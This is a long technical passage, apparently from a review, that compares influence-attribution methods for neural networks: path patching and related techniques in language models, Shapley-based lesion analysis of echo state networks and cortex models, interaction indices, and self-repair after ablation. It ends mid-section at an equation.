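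This removes the problem with relays in series. If C relays B's signal to T, the connections from B to C and from C to T each get 9, and the connection from A to B still gets 6. These credits are therefore better than MSA scores for comparing pathways of different lengths.

Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on linear models and found no error in its direct or indirect effects. Ordinary SHAP values also had no error for direct effects, but their average error for indirect effects was 0.8 on a nutrition dataset and 1.1 on a synthetic one. This test mainly checks that the method works as designed, because every order gives the correct answer in a linear model. In the network with the threshold, Shapley Flow has to average over orders, as the other methods do, and it gives 0.5, 3 and 4.5 to the three connections.

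Wang and colleagues also used a nonlinear model that predicted survival from 18 measurements of 9,932 people. For one person, ordinary SHAP gave age a score of 0.10, asymmetric Shapley values gave it 0.16, and Shapley Flow traced part of age's influence through blood pressure. They drew the causal graph themselves and call it an oversimplification. For a simulated feedforward network, the wiring provides the graph, so the same algorithm could score internal connections. The method doesn't allow loops, so a recurrent network would first have to be unrolled in time, with a separate copy of every unit for each step.

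### Path patching in language models

Researchers who study language models usually compare two inputs instead of an intact and a lesioned network. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats neurons and attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) as mediators between the input and the output. It examines gender bias in language models and reports that a small part of the network carried most of the effect, and that some components amplified the effect while others repressed it. This analysis measures how much of the input's effect passes through a unit, not how much one unit influences another.

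In *activation patching*, the basic operation, the analyst runs the model on two inputs that lead to different behavior, then replaces one component's activation in the first run with its activation from the second. The change in the output shows how much that component matters for the difference in behavior. *Path patching* narrows this to a particular path. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) describes a common version, which replaces the activation of the component at the start of the path and freezes every component off the path at its original value.

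Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalized the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that each path starts from its own copy of the input. In the network of A, B and T, A's output appears twice:

$$T = A_1 + 3(1 + 2A_2)$$

Setting $A_1$ to zero blocks only the direct route and lowers T to 9, while setting $A_2$ to zero blocks only the indirect route and lowers T to 4. The drops of 1 and 6 match Pearl's direct and indirect effects. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their procedure is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

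#### An experiment with repeated text

The method was tested on a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each. When the first word of an earlier pair appears again, such a model can predict the second. In the standard explanation, a previous-token head in the first layer records at each word which word came before it, and an *induction head* in the second layer uses this record to find the earlier occurrence and copy the word that followed.

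An attention head has three inputs. The query and the key determine which position it reads from, and the value determines what it copies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues claimed that only a few paths mattered for each input of the two induction heads. They tested each claim by feeding a different text into all the other paths to that input. A claim scored 100% if the model's loss on each word stayed the same, and 0% if the loss changed as much as when they fed a different text into every path through the induction heads.

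| Input to the induction heads | First claim | After adding or removing paths |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three claims together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The refined claims for the value and the query added paths through the first-layer heads at the same position. They explained much more of the effect, which shows that the induction heads use more than the simple explanation describes. Together, they still left about half of the effect unexplained.

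The first claims also show that the effects of separate paths in a real network need not add up to their joint effect. Patching the supposedly unimportant paths to the value, query and key separately left 35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7% unexplained, a total of 133.9%, but patching them all together left only 71.8%. Some of this gap may come from the measure, which averages absolute changes in loss and so need not add up even if the paths do not interact.

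#### Faster approximations

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for each component (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). *Attribution patching* avoids this by using a backward pass to calculate the gradient of the output with respect to each activation, then multiplying that gradient by the activation's change. A more accurate version averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs and still scores all components at once.

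The approximation assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant over the whole change. In the network with the threshold, it correctly predicts that closing the direct route lowers the output by 1, but it predicts a drop of 6 for closing the indirect route. The actual drop is 5, because T cannot fall below zero. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) predicts the largest errors where curvature, the change in the gradient, dominates. Its basic second-order correction needs two backward passes per head and prompt instead of one.

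### Path Contribution

Path patching measures a path's effect while the other paths stay in a particular state, usually intact. To compute a path's Shapley value, the analyst would have to patch the other paths in every combination, which is impossible in a large network. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gradient-based measure that takes less computation.

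The method gradually changes the input from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. At each step, it multiplies the gradients along the path to find how much that path adds to the change in output. The path's contribution is the sum over all the steps:

$$C_p = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial A^L}{\partial A^{L-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial A^1}{\partial A^0} \, \frac{\partial A^0}{\partial \alpha} \, d\alpha$$

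Here $A^0$ is the input unit at the start of path $p$, $A^1$ to $A^L$ are the later units on the path up to the output, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The contributions of all paths add up to the total change in output, and summing the contributions of the paths through a unit gives that unit's contribution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier measure, influence paths, has the same mathematical definition. They add the rules for combining paths into larger parts and a fast search for the strongest ones.

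In the network with the threshold, as both drives grow from 0 to 1, T's input grows from 0 to 10, and T starts to respond halfway. Over the second half, the three paths add 0.5, 1.5 and 3, which are half of their full signals of 1, 3 and 6. The table compares these contributions with the results of path patching, which either removes one path from the intact network or keeps one path and removes all the others.

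| Path | Remove one | Keep one | Shapley value | Path Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to T | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B to T | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A to B to T | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The match between the last two columns is a coincidence. With a threshold of 2 instead of 5, the Shapley values would be about 0.67, 2.17 and 5.17, and the path contributions 0.8, 2.4 and 4.8. Both sets add up to T's activity of 8, but they average over different situations: the Shapley value includes cases where some paths are open and others closed, whereas Path Contribution strengthens all paths together. Path Contribution also needs an output that changes without jumps. If the target is either on or off, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the method would miss the influence completely.

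Liu and colleagues make the same comparison with a toy network that computes $a + b - ab$. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1. The direct paths contribute 1 each and the two paths through the product contribute −1/2 each, and these contributions equal the paths' Shapley values. Removing one path at a time counts the product twice, so the effects sum to 0, while keeping one path at a time never counts the product, so the effects sum to 2. The contributions match the Shapley values in any network whose output is a sum of products in which each path's copy of the input occurs at most once.

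#### Tests on trained networks

Liu and colleagues then compared the measures in a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They took the 100 strongest paths from one neuron and measured each path's patching effect in 3,001 situations, most with a random selection of other first-layer neurons set to baseline. The contributions followed the patching effects closely, and the differences between the two were much smaller than the variation between many of the situations. This supports using the method to summarize path patching with little computation, although the test covered only one neuron and images of one digit.

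The same neuron was often active on images of a 3, yet it had little net effect on the network's score for that digit. It had 16,384 paths to this score, including strong excitatory and inhibitory paths that nearly canceled out. A unit's influence score alone would not distinguish this neuron from one whose paths are all weak.

Scoring a path takes one backward pass per integration step, and Liu and colleagues used 64 steps for the digit classifier. There are too many paths to score them all, so their search starts at the input and calculates an upper limit on the scores of all paths that share the same beginning. It always extends the beginning with the highest limit, and stops once it has found $k$ complete paths whose scores no remaining limit exceeds. In a 12-layer network with about $10^{28}$ paths, it found the strongest 100,000 in 11 minutes on a laptop. The search is not guaranteed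 to stay fast in larger networks. Storing the gradients between one pair of layers in GPT-2 small, an early language model, would take 2.5 terabytes.

Liu and colleagues also report that fewer than 0.1% of the paths in a network with three hidden layers account for half of its output, compared with nearly 10% of the neurons in a layer. They conclude that the computation is sparser across paths than across neurons. But the network has about 1.6 billion paths, so 0.1% is 1.6 million paths, whereas 10% of a layer is about 13 neurons. A short list of paths may explain one neuron's effect well, but it is unlikely to replace a list of neurons as a description of the whole network.

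### Which method answers which question

The costs below are for one input and one target. "Orders" means the number of random orders that the analyst samples.

| Method | What it scores | Question it answers | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting one connection | Internal connections | What does the intact network lose without this connection? | 2 runs |
| Connections as players | Internal connections | What is each connection's share of the target's activity? | Connections × orders |
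| Pearl's natural effects | Any variables in a causal model, including units | How much of a source's total effect bypasses the mediators? | 4 runs per source |
| Causal Shapley values | Input features | How much of a feature's score is direct? | Features × orders, each with repeated sampling of the other features |
| The same split with lesions | Internal units | How much of a unit's score is direct? | Up to twice an ordinary MSA |
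| Asymmetric Shapley values | Input features | How much credit goes to root causes or to immediate causes? | Features × orders, with a model of the missing features |
| Shapley Flow | Connections between input features | How much influence crosses each connection? | Paths × orders (10,000 orders in the published tests) |
| Activation patching | Internal units | How much of the difference between two inputs passes through this unit? | 1 run per unit, plus 2 shared runs |
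| Path patching | Internal paths | How much of that difference passes along these paths? | About 1 run per set of paths, plus 2 shared runs |
| Attribution patching | Internal units or connections | Roughly what would patching each one show? | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass for all of them |
| Path Contribution | Paths from input to output | How does the change from a baseline divide among the paths? | 1 backward pass per integration step for each path |

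## Comparing measured influence with the wiring in recurrent networks and brain models

Scoring individual paths takes a lot of computation when every unit is both a source and a target, so studies of whole networks have mostly computed an influence matrix and compared it with the wiring diagram. Two studies by overlapping teams in Hamburg did this and got results that look contradictory. In a well-tuned echo state network, the connections poorly predicted how strongly units influenced one another, but in a model of the human cortex, a simple formula predicted influence from the connections almost perfectly.

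### The echo state network

In *Causal influences decouple from their underlying network structure in echo state networks* (2022), Kayson Fakhar, Fatemeh Hadaeghi and Claus Hilgetag analyzed an echo state network with a biologically inspired pattern of connections. They used MSA to measure each unit's contribution to the network's output, then took the units as targets to measure how much each one influenced the others. They compared two versions of the network with the same pattern of connections but different parameter settings, and found that the wiring determined how units interacted in the badly tuned version, while units in the well-tuned version interacted largely irrespective of it.

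The first result means that a direct connection between two units was a poor guide to the influence between them. According to the talk from ICNS Hamburg, this was because units frequently influenced each other through intermediate units. The wiring still mattered, since the units have no other way to affect one another.

A small network shows how the same wiring can produce both results. Unit A has a drive of 1 and connects to T with a weight of 0.1. A also connects to five relays, and each relay connects to T, all with weights of 0.5. Every unit sums its inputs. A therefore sends T a signal of 0.1 directly and 1.25 through the relays, and MSA credits A with half of the 1.25. The table shows what happens when all the weights shrink by the same factor.

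| Weights multiplied by | A's score with a relay as target | A's score with T as target | A's total effect on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.725 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.206 | 0.363 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.023 |

With the original weights, A influences T more than it influences any relay, although its connection to T is only a fifth as strong as its connection to each relay. With the smallest weights, A influences each relay more than it influences T. Halving every weight halves the direct signal but cuts the signal through the relays to a quarter, so direct connections account for most of the influence when weights are small.

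Designers of echo state networks usually tune the overall scale of the internal weights, so a difference in how far signals travel could explain the 2022 result. Other settings could matter too. For example, strong input can push tanh units into the flat part of their response, where they hardly react to one another.

Fakhar, Hadaeghi and Hilgetag suggest that widespread indirect interactions may contribute to the network's good performance. Comparing a good setting with a bad one gives only weak evidence for this, because the settings may have affected performance in other ways. A stronger test would be to change the settings gradually and check whether performance rises and falls with the amount of indirect influence.

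### The model of the human cortex

For their 2025 brain study, Fakhar and colleagues used scans of 70 healthy adults. One type of scan traces bundles of nerve fibers, and the density of fibers between two regions served as the weight of their connection. The resulting wiring diagram has 219 regions and no negative weights. Its connections have no direction because this type of scan does not show which way signals travel.

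The main model is linear. Each region's activity $x_i$ decays over time while the region receives input from its neighbors and its own random noise:

$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = -x_i + g\sum_j W_{ij}x_j + \sigma\xi_i$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection between regions $i$ and $j$, $\xi_i$ is the noise, $\sigma$ is its strength, and $\tau$ sets the speed of the decay. The coupling $g$ scales all the connections equally. The researchers normalized the weights so that activity would grow without limit if $g$ exceeded 1. They then set $g$ to 0.74, the value at which the correlations between simulated regions best matched those in the participants' resting brain scans.

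Every region influenced every other, though often only slightly. When the researchers grouped the regions into nine functional networks, each network's share of the influence differed from an equal split by about 3% at most. The default mode network, a set of regions active at rest, stood out because its regions had strong and fairly uniform influence on one another and on the rest of the brain.

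#### Weakly connected hubs

Among connected pairs of regions, influence correlated with connection weight at 0.95. In some pairs, influence was far greater than the weak connection would suggest. These were mostly pairs of distant hubs on the inner surface of the hemispheres, in areas such as the precuneus and the anterior cingulate cortex. These hubs belong to the brain's *rich club*, a group of highly connected regions that also connect densely to one another. They also had the most influence on regions they were not directly connected to.

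Fakhar and colleagues give an explanation similar to the one in the first row of the table above. Two hubs have many neighbors in common or nearby, so signals reach the target by parallel routes that make up for the weak direct connection. The researchers tested this by varying how quickly signals fade in a simplified formula for the network. Influence stayed close to what the connection weights predicted when signals faded quickly, but many pairs departed from that prediction when signals faded slowly.

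The effect does not depend on the exact wiring of the human brain. It persisted, although less clearly, when the researchers shuffled the connections while preserving each region's total strength, and when they kept the connections and shuffled the weights. It disappeared only in synthetic networks with random connections and random weights. Weak links between highly connected units therefore seem enough to produce it.

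#### Predicting influence from the wiring

Neuroscientists use *communication models* to estimate from a wiring diagram how easily signals pass between two regions. Some assume that signals take the shortest route, while others let them spread along every route. Fakhar and colleagues compared several of these models with their influence matrix.

| Formula | Assumption | Variance in influence explained |
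|---|---|---|
| Search information | A random walker has to find the shortest route | 68% |
| Communicability | Signals spread along all routes, and a route of $k$ steps has weight $1/k!$ | 88% |
| Scaled communicability | The same, with an adjustable rate of fading | 89% |
| Linear attenuation | Signals spread along all routes, and a route of $k$ steps has weight $\alpha^k$ | 90% |
| Spatial autoregressive model | Each region sums its neighbors' activity and its own noise | 99.7% |

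The last three formulas each have one parameter, which the researchers fitted to the influence matrix. Fitting one parameter to 47,742 source-target pairs carries little risk of overfitting. Shortest-path efficiency, the most widely used of the formulas, had a nonlinear relationship with influence, as did two others.

The spatial autoregressive model predicts the covariance of the regions' activity:

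$$(I - \alpha\hat{W})^{-1}(I - \alpha\hat{W})^{-\top}$$

Here $\hat{W}$ is the wiring matrix with each row scaled to sum to 1, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\alpha$ sets how slowly signals fade. For each $k$, expanding the two inverses gives $k+1$ terms with $k$ steps in total, each with weight $\alpha^k$. At the best-fitting $\alpha$ of 0.43, the three-step terms have 0.37 times the total weight of the one-step terms, and the six-step terms have 0.05 times. Communicability discounts long routes much more steeply, with corresponding ratios of 0.17 and 0.001.

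Fakhar and colleagues estimate that communicability makes signals fade almost seven times too fast. This estimate comes from fitting the autoregressive model to communicability, which gave an $\alpha$ of 0.06. But no single ratio describes the difference, because the gap between the two formulas widens with every step. The fit is also nearly as good for any $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.7.

They conclude that signaling in the brain is best described as *broadcasting*, in which a region sends its signal along all its connections at once. The evidence for this is weaker than the fit suggests, because every region in the simulation already sends its activity to all its neighbors, which favors a formula that assumes broadcasting over one that restricts signals to a single route. The comparison shows which formula best approximates the simulation, but not whether real brains route their signals.

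The formulas are still useful as a faster alternative to MSA. In their reply to the *eLife* reviewers, Fakhar and colleagues estimate that MSA would take up to three days per person for a network of 100 regions on a modern processor with 32 to 64 threads. They suggest using the autoregressive model instead when the time course of the influence does not matter.

#### Networks with directed connections

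The shortcut is unreliable for networks whose connections have a direction. Fakhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with wiring diagrams made by tracing nerve fibers with dyes or viruses. The table gives each formula's correlation with measured influence.

| Formula | Macaque, 29 areas | Mouse, 112 regions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial autoregressive model | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Linear attenuation | 0.24 | 0.18 |
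| Scaled communicability | 0.23 | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.21 means the autoregressive model explains only about 4% of the variance in the mouse. The researchers suspect that network size matters, but say they would need synthetic networks to separate its effect from those of density, reciprocity and other properties.

Another possible reason is that the formula is a covariance, which is the same in both directions, so the model cannot represent a region that influences another without being influenced in return. It also assigns a positive value to two regions that only receive signals from the same third region. That is reasonable in an undirected network, where the third region can relay signals between the other two, but in a directed network the two might have no influence on each other. These problems cannot be the whole explanation, though, because linear attenuation has neither of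 them and did no better in the mouse.

An *eLife* reviewer asked how the direction of connections affects the interpretation. Fakhar and colleagues replied that, in a directed network, the analysis should distinguish hubs that mainly send influence from hubs that mainly receive it, and some regions may be unreachable from others. They added that the poor fit had led them to study reciprocal connections in a separate paper.

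### How far influence travels

Fakhar and colleagues tested how far signals travel by predicting the influence matrix from routes of up to 15 steps. A single predictor fit best at six steps, explaining 75% of the variance. A regression with every route length as a separate predictor explained 96%, with routes of five, six and eight steps contributing most. They conclude that influence declines markedly after six to eight steps, in a network where the most distant regions are about ten steps apart.

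These step counts are less precise than they look. Communicability explains 88% of the variance even though routes of more than six steps make up under 0.01% of its value, so the result for six steps depends heavily on how the formula discounts each step. The regression's selection of eight steps over seven also means little, because the matrices for long routes become more similar as the number of steps grows, and a regression designed to keep few predictors may select almost arbitrarily among similar ones.

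The way MSA divides credit probably contributes to the decline as well, although the brain study does not discuss this. Under the equal-division rule, a source's share of a path's signal shrinks with distance, and the variance squares that share. Suppose a source starts a chain in which every connection passes on 80% of the signal:

| Steps to the target | Variance of the signal that arrives | Variance of the source's contribution |
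|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 0.11 | 0.003 |

Both columns are relative to their values at one step. If an analyst attributed the whole decline in the last column to fading, they would conclude that each connection passes on about 56% of the signal instead of 80%.

The cortex has many parallel routes of different lengths, so the size of this effect there is hard to predict, but its direction is clearer. Equal division makes influence appear to fade too quickly. This strengthens the finding that communicability discounts long routes too steeply, but weakens the evidence for a natural limit of six to eight steps. Equal division also favors directly connected units, because a source gets all the credit for a signal it sends directly. In the middle row of the table for A and the relays, A has a larger total effect on T than on a relay, but a smaller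 score for T. Part of the 0.95 correlation between influence and connection weight may therefore come from the method.

Lesioning one region at a time would measure total effects, which are not divided among the units on a path. Measuring every region's total effect on every other would take only one intact run and 219 lesioned runs with the same noise. If total effects declined more slowly with distance than the MSA scores, the difference would show how much of the scores' decline came from dividing credit.

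### How much the model of each region matters

Fakhar and colleagues repeated the analysis with two more complex models of the human cortex. One passed each region's input through a tanh function, with enough noise to take it beyond the function's nearly linear range. The other treated each region as an oscillator, with delays in the signals between regions. Influence in the linear model explained 98% of the variance in influence in the tanh model and 94% in the oscillator model. A linear model with a random coupling, rather than one fitted to the brain scans, also agreed closely with the fitted model (93%).

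From such comparisons, Fakhar (2024) concludes in his doctoral thesis that structure largely determines the total influence of one region on another. This conclusion holds for the overall strength of influence, but the time course of each contribution depended on the model, and taking the variance discards that time course.

All regions within each model also follow the same rules. Real brain regions differ from one another, and Fakhar and colleagues expect that adding these differences would weaken both the link between influence and wiring and the fit of the simple formulas. None of the models has inhibitory connections between regions. Because the weights are all positive, every route in the linear model adds to the influence, whereas inhibitory routes could cancel it.

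The agreement between models does not mean any of them resembles the brain. The linear model's correlations between regions correlated with the measured ones at only 0.23, which is about 5% of the variance. (Influence also correlates with measured functional connectivity at 0.23, but that is a separate result.) The oscillator model did slightly better, at 0.35. Fitting the models more closely might not change the influence matrix much, since even a random coupling gave nearly the same one. But this also means the matrix depends little on the recorded activity and is mostly a transformation of the wiring diagram.

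An *eLife* reviewer objected that a single set of correlations over a whole scan captures little of how activity changes over time. Fakhar and colleagues accepted this limit, but replied that the communication models are also static and that fitting the dynamics better seemed to make little difference to a static result.

### Whether the scores describe optimal communication

In their brain study, Fakhar and colleagues call the influence matrix the "optimal influence" of the regions and describe it as an equilibrium in which no region can increase its influence. The editors of *eLife* rated the work important and its evidence compelling. But in a review published with the preprint, one reviewer pointed out that describing the matrix this way treats brain regions as competing agents, and asked for biological evidence that they optimize their influence.

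In reply, Fakhar and colleagues called this a fundamental point and said they had started a new project to address it. They said the current study formalizes the common assumption that brain regions optimize communication and works out what communication would look like if that were true. In the published paper, they added that the equilibrium lies in the space of possible ways to divide up a target's activity, not in the activity itself.

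That clarification is correct, but it undermines the first part of the reply. MSA only divides up the activity of a network whose connections are fixed, so it does not maximize anything. In the earlier network where A scored 4 and B scored 6, neither unit could change its score. If someone halved all the weights, MSA would produce new scores that were just as "optimal". The same is true of a brain damaged by disease, which the reviewer raised in another question as a case where optimality might fail. The scores therefore cannot show what would happen if regions maximized their influence, or whether a brain communicates well.

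The link to equilibrium comes from bargaining theories in which players who negotiate over a fixed sum under certain rules end up with their Shapley values. Fakhar and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people playing a simplified bidding game often settled on similar divisions. This supports the Shapley value as an account of how people might share money, but brain regions do not negotiate over credit.

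In a 2025 conference presentation, *Characterizing optimal communication in the human brain*, Fakhar, Hadaeghi and colleagues then compared the influence matrix with the responses of cortical regions to electrical stimulation elsewhere in the cortex. They conclude that the brain's communication is probably close to optimal. A match with the stimulation data would be good evidence that the matrix predicts how signals spread, whereas the poor fit to brain scans is not. But a match would not show that the spread is optimal, because an inefficient network could match its own influence matrix equally well.

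### Why the two studies differ

The two studies disagree partly because they use "structure" in different senses. The echo state study tested whether the connection between two units predicts the influence between them. The brain study's strongest result concerns the whole wiring diagram, including every indirect route. The whole diagram can predict influence well even where individual connections predict it poorly, as with the weakly connected hubs. The 0.95 correlation is for individual connections, but it excludes all pairs of regions with no direct connection.

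Even so, influence between connected pairs in the cortex model seems to follow the connection weights more closely than influence between units in the well-tuned echo state network did. One possible reason is that tuning let signals travel further in the echo state network. In the brain study's own test, influence departed further from the connection weights when signals faded slowly. However, changing the coupling had little effect on influence in the cortex model, whereas changing the echo state network's parameters had a large effect.

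The signs of the weights may matter more. Echo state networks usually have both positive and negative weights, so an indirect route can cancel or reverse the effect of a direct connection. If three of A's five relays had a negative weight to T, A's score with T as target would fall from 0.725 to −0.025, even though its direct connection to T is positive. This cannot happen in the linear cortex model, because all its weights are positive. Making some of the cortex model's connections negative, without changing their strengths, would test this explanation. The analyst would need to replace the variance with a summary that keeps the sign of each contribution, such as the average response to a constant input.

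## Finding redundancy and cooperation that the average hides

A unit with a Shapley value of 1/2 may contribute 1/2 in every coalition, duplicate another unit (as in the OR network) or need a partner (as in the AND network). To tell these cases apart, the analyst has to examine units in pairs. For two units $i$ and $j$ and a coalition $S$ that contains neither, the *interaction* is the joint effect of adding both units minus the effects of adding each one separately:

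$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

The *interaction index* averages this quantity over all coalitions of the other units, first within each coalition size and then across sizes, as the Shapley value does. With only two sources, the only coalition of other units is the empty one, so the index is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for AND. It is 0 for two units that contribute independently.

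The paper by Keinan and colleagues that introduced MSA covered interactions as well as contributions. Fakhar and Hilgetag compute the interaction index for two units by finding the Shapley value of the pair treated as one compound unit, then subtracting each unit's Shapley value with the other lesioned. They call a positive result "net synergy" and a negative one "net redundancy".

In the earlier network where T needs A and at least one of B and C, the interaction of A and B is 1 with C lesioned and 0 with C intact, so their index is 1/2. The interaction of B and C is 0 with A lesioned and −1 with A intact, so their index is −1/2. The positive index correctly shows that A needs a partner, and the negative index that B and C can replace each other.

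But the index is also an average, so interactions of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose T is on when an odd number of its three sources are intact. Any two sources have an interaction of −2 when the third is lesioned and 2 when it is intact, so their index is 0. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, prove a related result for a model that predicts whether an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1. No two inputs help the prediction without the third, yet some standard indices give every pair a score of 0 and others give every pair 1/4 or −1/4. Aghilar and colleagues therefore record the strongest positive and the strongest negative interaction in any coalition instead of the average.

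### When a positive interaction is a chain

In the linear network where A drives B and both drive T, the interaction index of A and B is 10 − 1 − 3 + 0 = 6, which equals the signal that travels from A through B to T. T only adds its inputs, so the two units do not cooperate nonlinearly. The index is positive because lesioning either unit breaks the chain. If A inhibited B with a weight of −2, the index would be −6, and an analyst might mistake the pair for duplicates.

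An earlier network had no connection between A and B but produced the same coalition values, because T added 6 times their product. Cutting connections distinguishes the two networks. Without the connection from A to B, T's activity in this network is 4 and the interaction is 4 − 1 − 3 + 0 = 0. The earlier network has no such connection to cut, so its interaction stays at 6. In a larger network, the analyst has to cut every route between the two units, including routes through other units.

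Removing only the units' drives, as in the measure of intrinsic contributions, also distinguishes the two networks. In the first, A's drive adds 7 to T whether or not B's drive is present, so the interaction is 0. In the second, A's drive adds 1 when B's is absent and 7 when it is present, so the interaction is still 6.

Activation patching resembles this second test, because the other units keep responding while they process a different input. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a component has no interaction with the rest of the model if everything downstream of it is linear apart from a constant. An interaction found by patching is therefore evidence of nonlinearity, whereas one found by lesioning may only mean that the units form a chain.

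### Interactions in the Space Invaders network

The most detailed published example of these interactions is Fakhar and Hilgetag's small game-playing network. It had 12 input neurons, one hidden neuron, six outputs (one for each action) and 51 connections. A separate network compressed each screen into six numbers, and the 12 inputs took the numbers for two frames at a time so that the input showed which way shots were moving.

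Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved the network's wiring with an algorithm called NEAT, which adds, removes and adjusts connections at random and breeds the next generation from the best players. They ran it 32 times with 128 networks per generation and kept the network with the highest score, 1,300 points. That network later averaged 337 points, which suggests that luck contributed a lot to its high score. Human players average 1,652. The network had still learned something, because it averaged only 175 points when its inputs were noise and 129 when the researchers shuffled its weights.

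For each single lesion, the researchers ran 512 trials of 16 games. For MSA they sampled 1,000 orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which produced around 70,000 different combinations of lesions. The two methods disagreed on several points:

| | Single lesions | MSA |
|---|---|---|
| Most important neurons | −1 and −9 | 0 |
| Neurons that hindered play | 4 and −5 | −4 |
| Most important connection | 0 to itself | 0 to itself |
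| Connection from −4 to 0 | Little effect | Large negative score |

Single lesions that lowered the score more also changed the correlations between the neurons' activities more, while the Shapley values were unrelated to these changes. This seemed to support the single-lesion results, but both measurements came from the same single lesions, so their agreement could not show what happens when two elements fail together.

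Fakhar and Hilgetag then computed the interaction index for all 1,275 pairs of connections. Most indices were close to zero, but a few pairs were strongly redundant. The pair with the largest positive index was neuron 0's connection to itself and the connection from neuron −4 to neuron 0.

These two connections compete over neuron 0, the "no action" neuron. Neuron −1 excited neuron 4, which stood for an action that the network often chose. In the recorded activity, neuron −1 tended to become less active when neuron −4 became more active, so neuron 4 weakened just as neuron 0 received more input. The loop mattered at these moments because without it neuron 0 won and the player froze.

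Simplified to good play (1) and frozen play (0), the four cases look like this:

| Connection from −4 to 0 | Loop on neuron 0 | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Lesioned | Lesioned | 1 |
| Lesioned | Intact | 1 |
| Intact | Lesioned | 0 |
| Intact | Intact | 1 |

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 1, the same as for AND. But the network performs just as well with neither connection as with both. The loop scores 1/2 because it prevents harm from the other connection, which scores −1/2. "Synergy" is a misleading name for this. Fakhar and Hilgetag call the arrangement suboptimal, since evolution could have removed the harmful input instead.

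They also found many other pairs in which one connection hurts performance when the other is lesioned but helps when the other is intact. This result is less certain than the one for the main pair, which direct lesions and the recorded activity both support. They sampled only 100 orders for the interactions and considered only pairs whose index was more than two standard deviations from the mean, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary.

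### Self-repair in language models

When researchers remove a component of a language model, later components often change their behavior to make up for part of the loss, which is called *self-repair*. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied it in a 7-billion-parameter model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured the *logit* of the predicted word, which is the score the model gives a word before converting scores into probabilities.

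In most layers, a lesion's total effect on the predicted word's logit was smaller than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, since a lesion might also disrupt later layers. After a lesion, a later attention layer contributed more, and some later layers of neurons that normally lower the logit lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these changes offset about 70% of the loss. This self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off units at random during training. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused self-repair.

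In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same phenomenon when they lesioned single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the part of the lost direct effect that does not show up in the output. If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit and lesioning it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. The amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the lost direct effect.

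Some self-repair needs no response from other heads or neurons. Before the output, these models divide the combined signal of all components by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually shrinks that signal, so the division amplifies what remains. According to Rushing and Nanda, this may account for 30% of self-repair. In GPT-2 small, *Copy Suppression* (2023) traced 39% of the self-repair in one task to two heads that normally lower the answer's score.

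#### Backups and counterweights

In that task, the model should complete "Mary and John went to a store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three *name-mover* heads write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that lesioning all three lowers the correct name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of eight backup heads then rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Lesioning the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

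Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a unit's behavior in the intact model, including its single-lesion effect, can distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant unit. They lesion the name movers and measure how much the effect of lesioning each remaining head grows. This ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The evidence is weaker outside this task. In 12 tests across four types of circuit, this growth and the measured repair agreed in direction in 11, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12.

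Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on after a lesion. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons per model that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They changed the activity of these core neurons gradually, from its value on a true statement to its value on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how much 81 later units contributed to the answer. Most followed a straight line:

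$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

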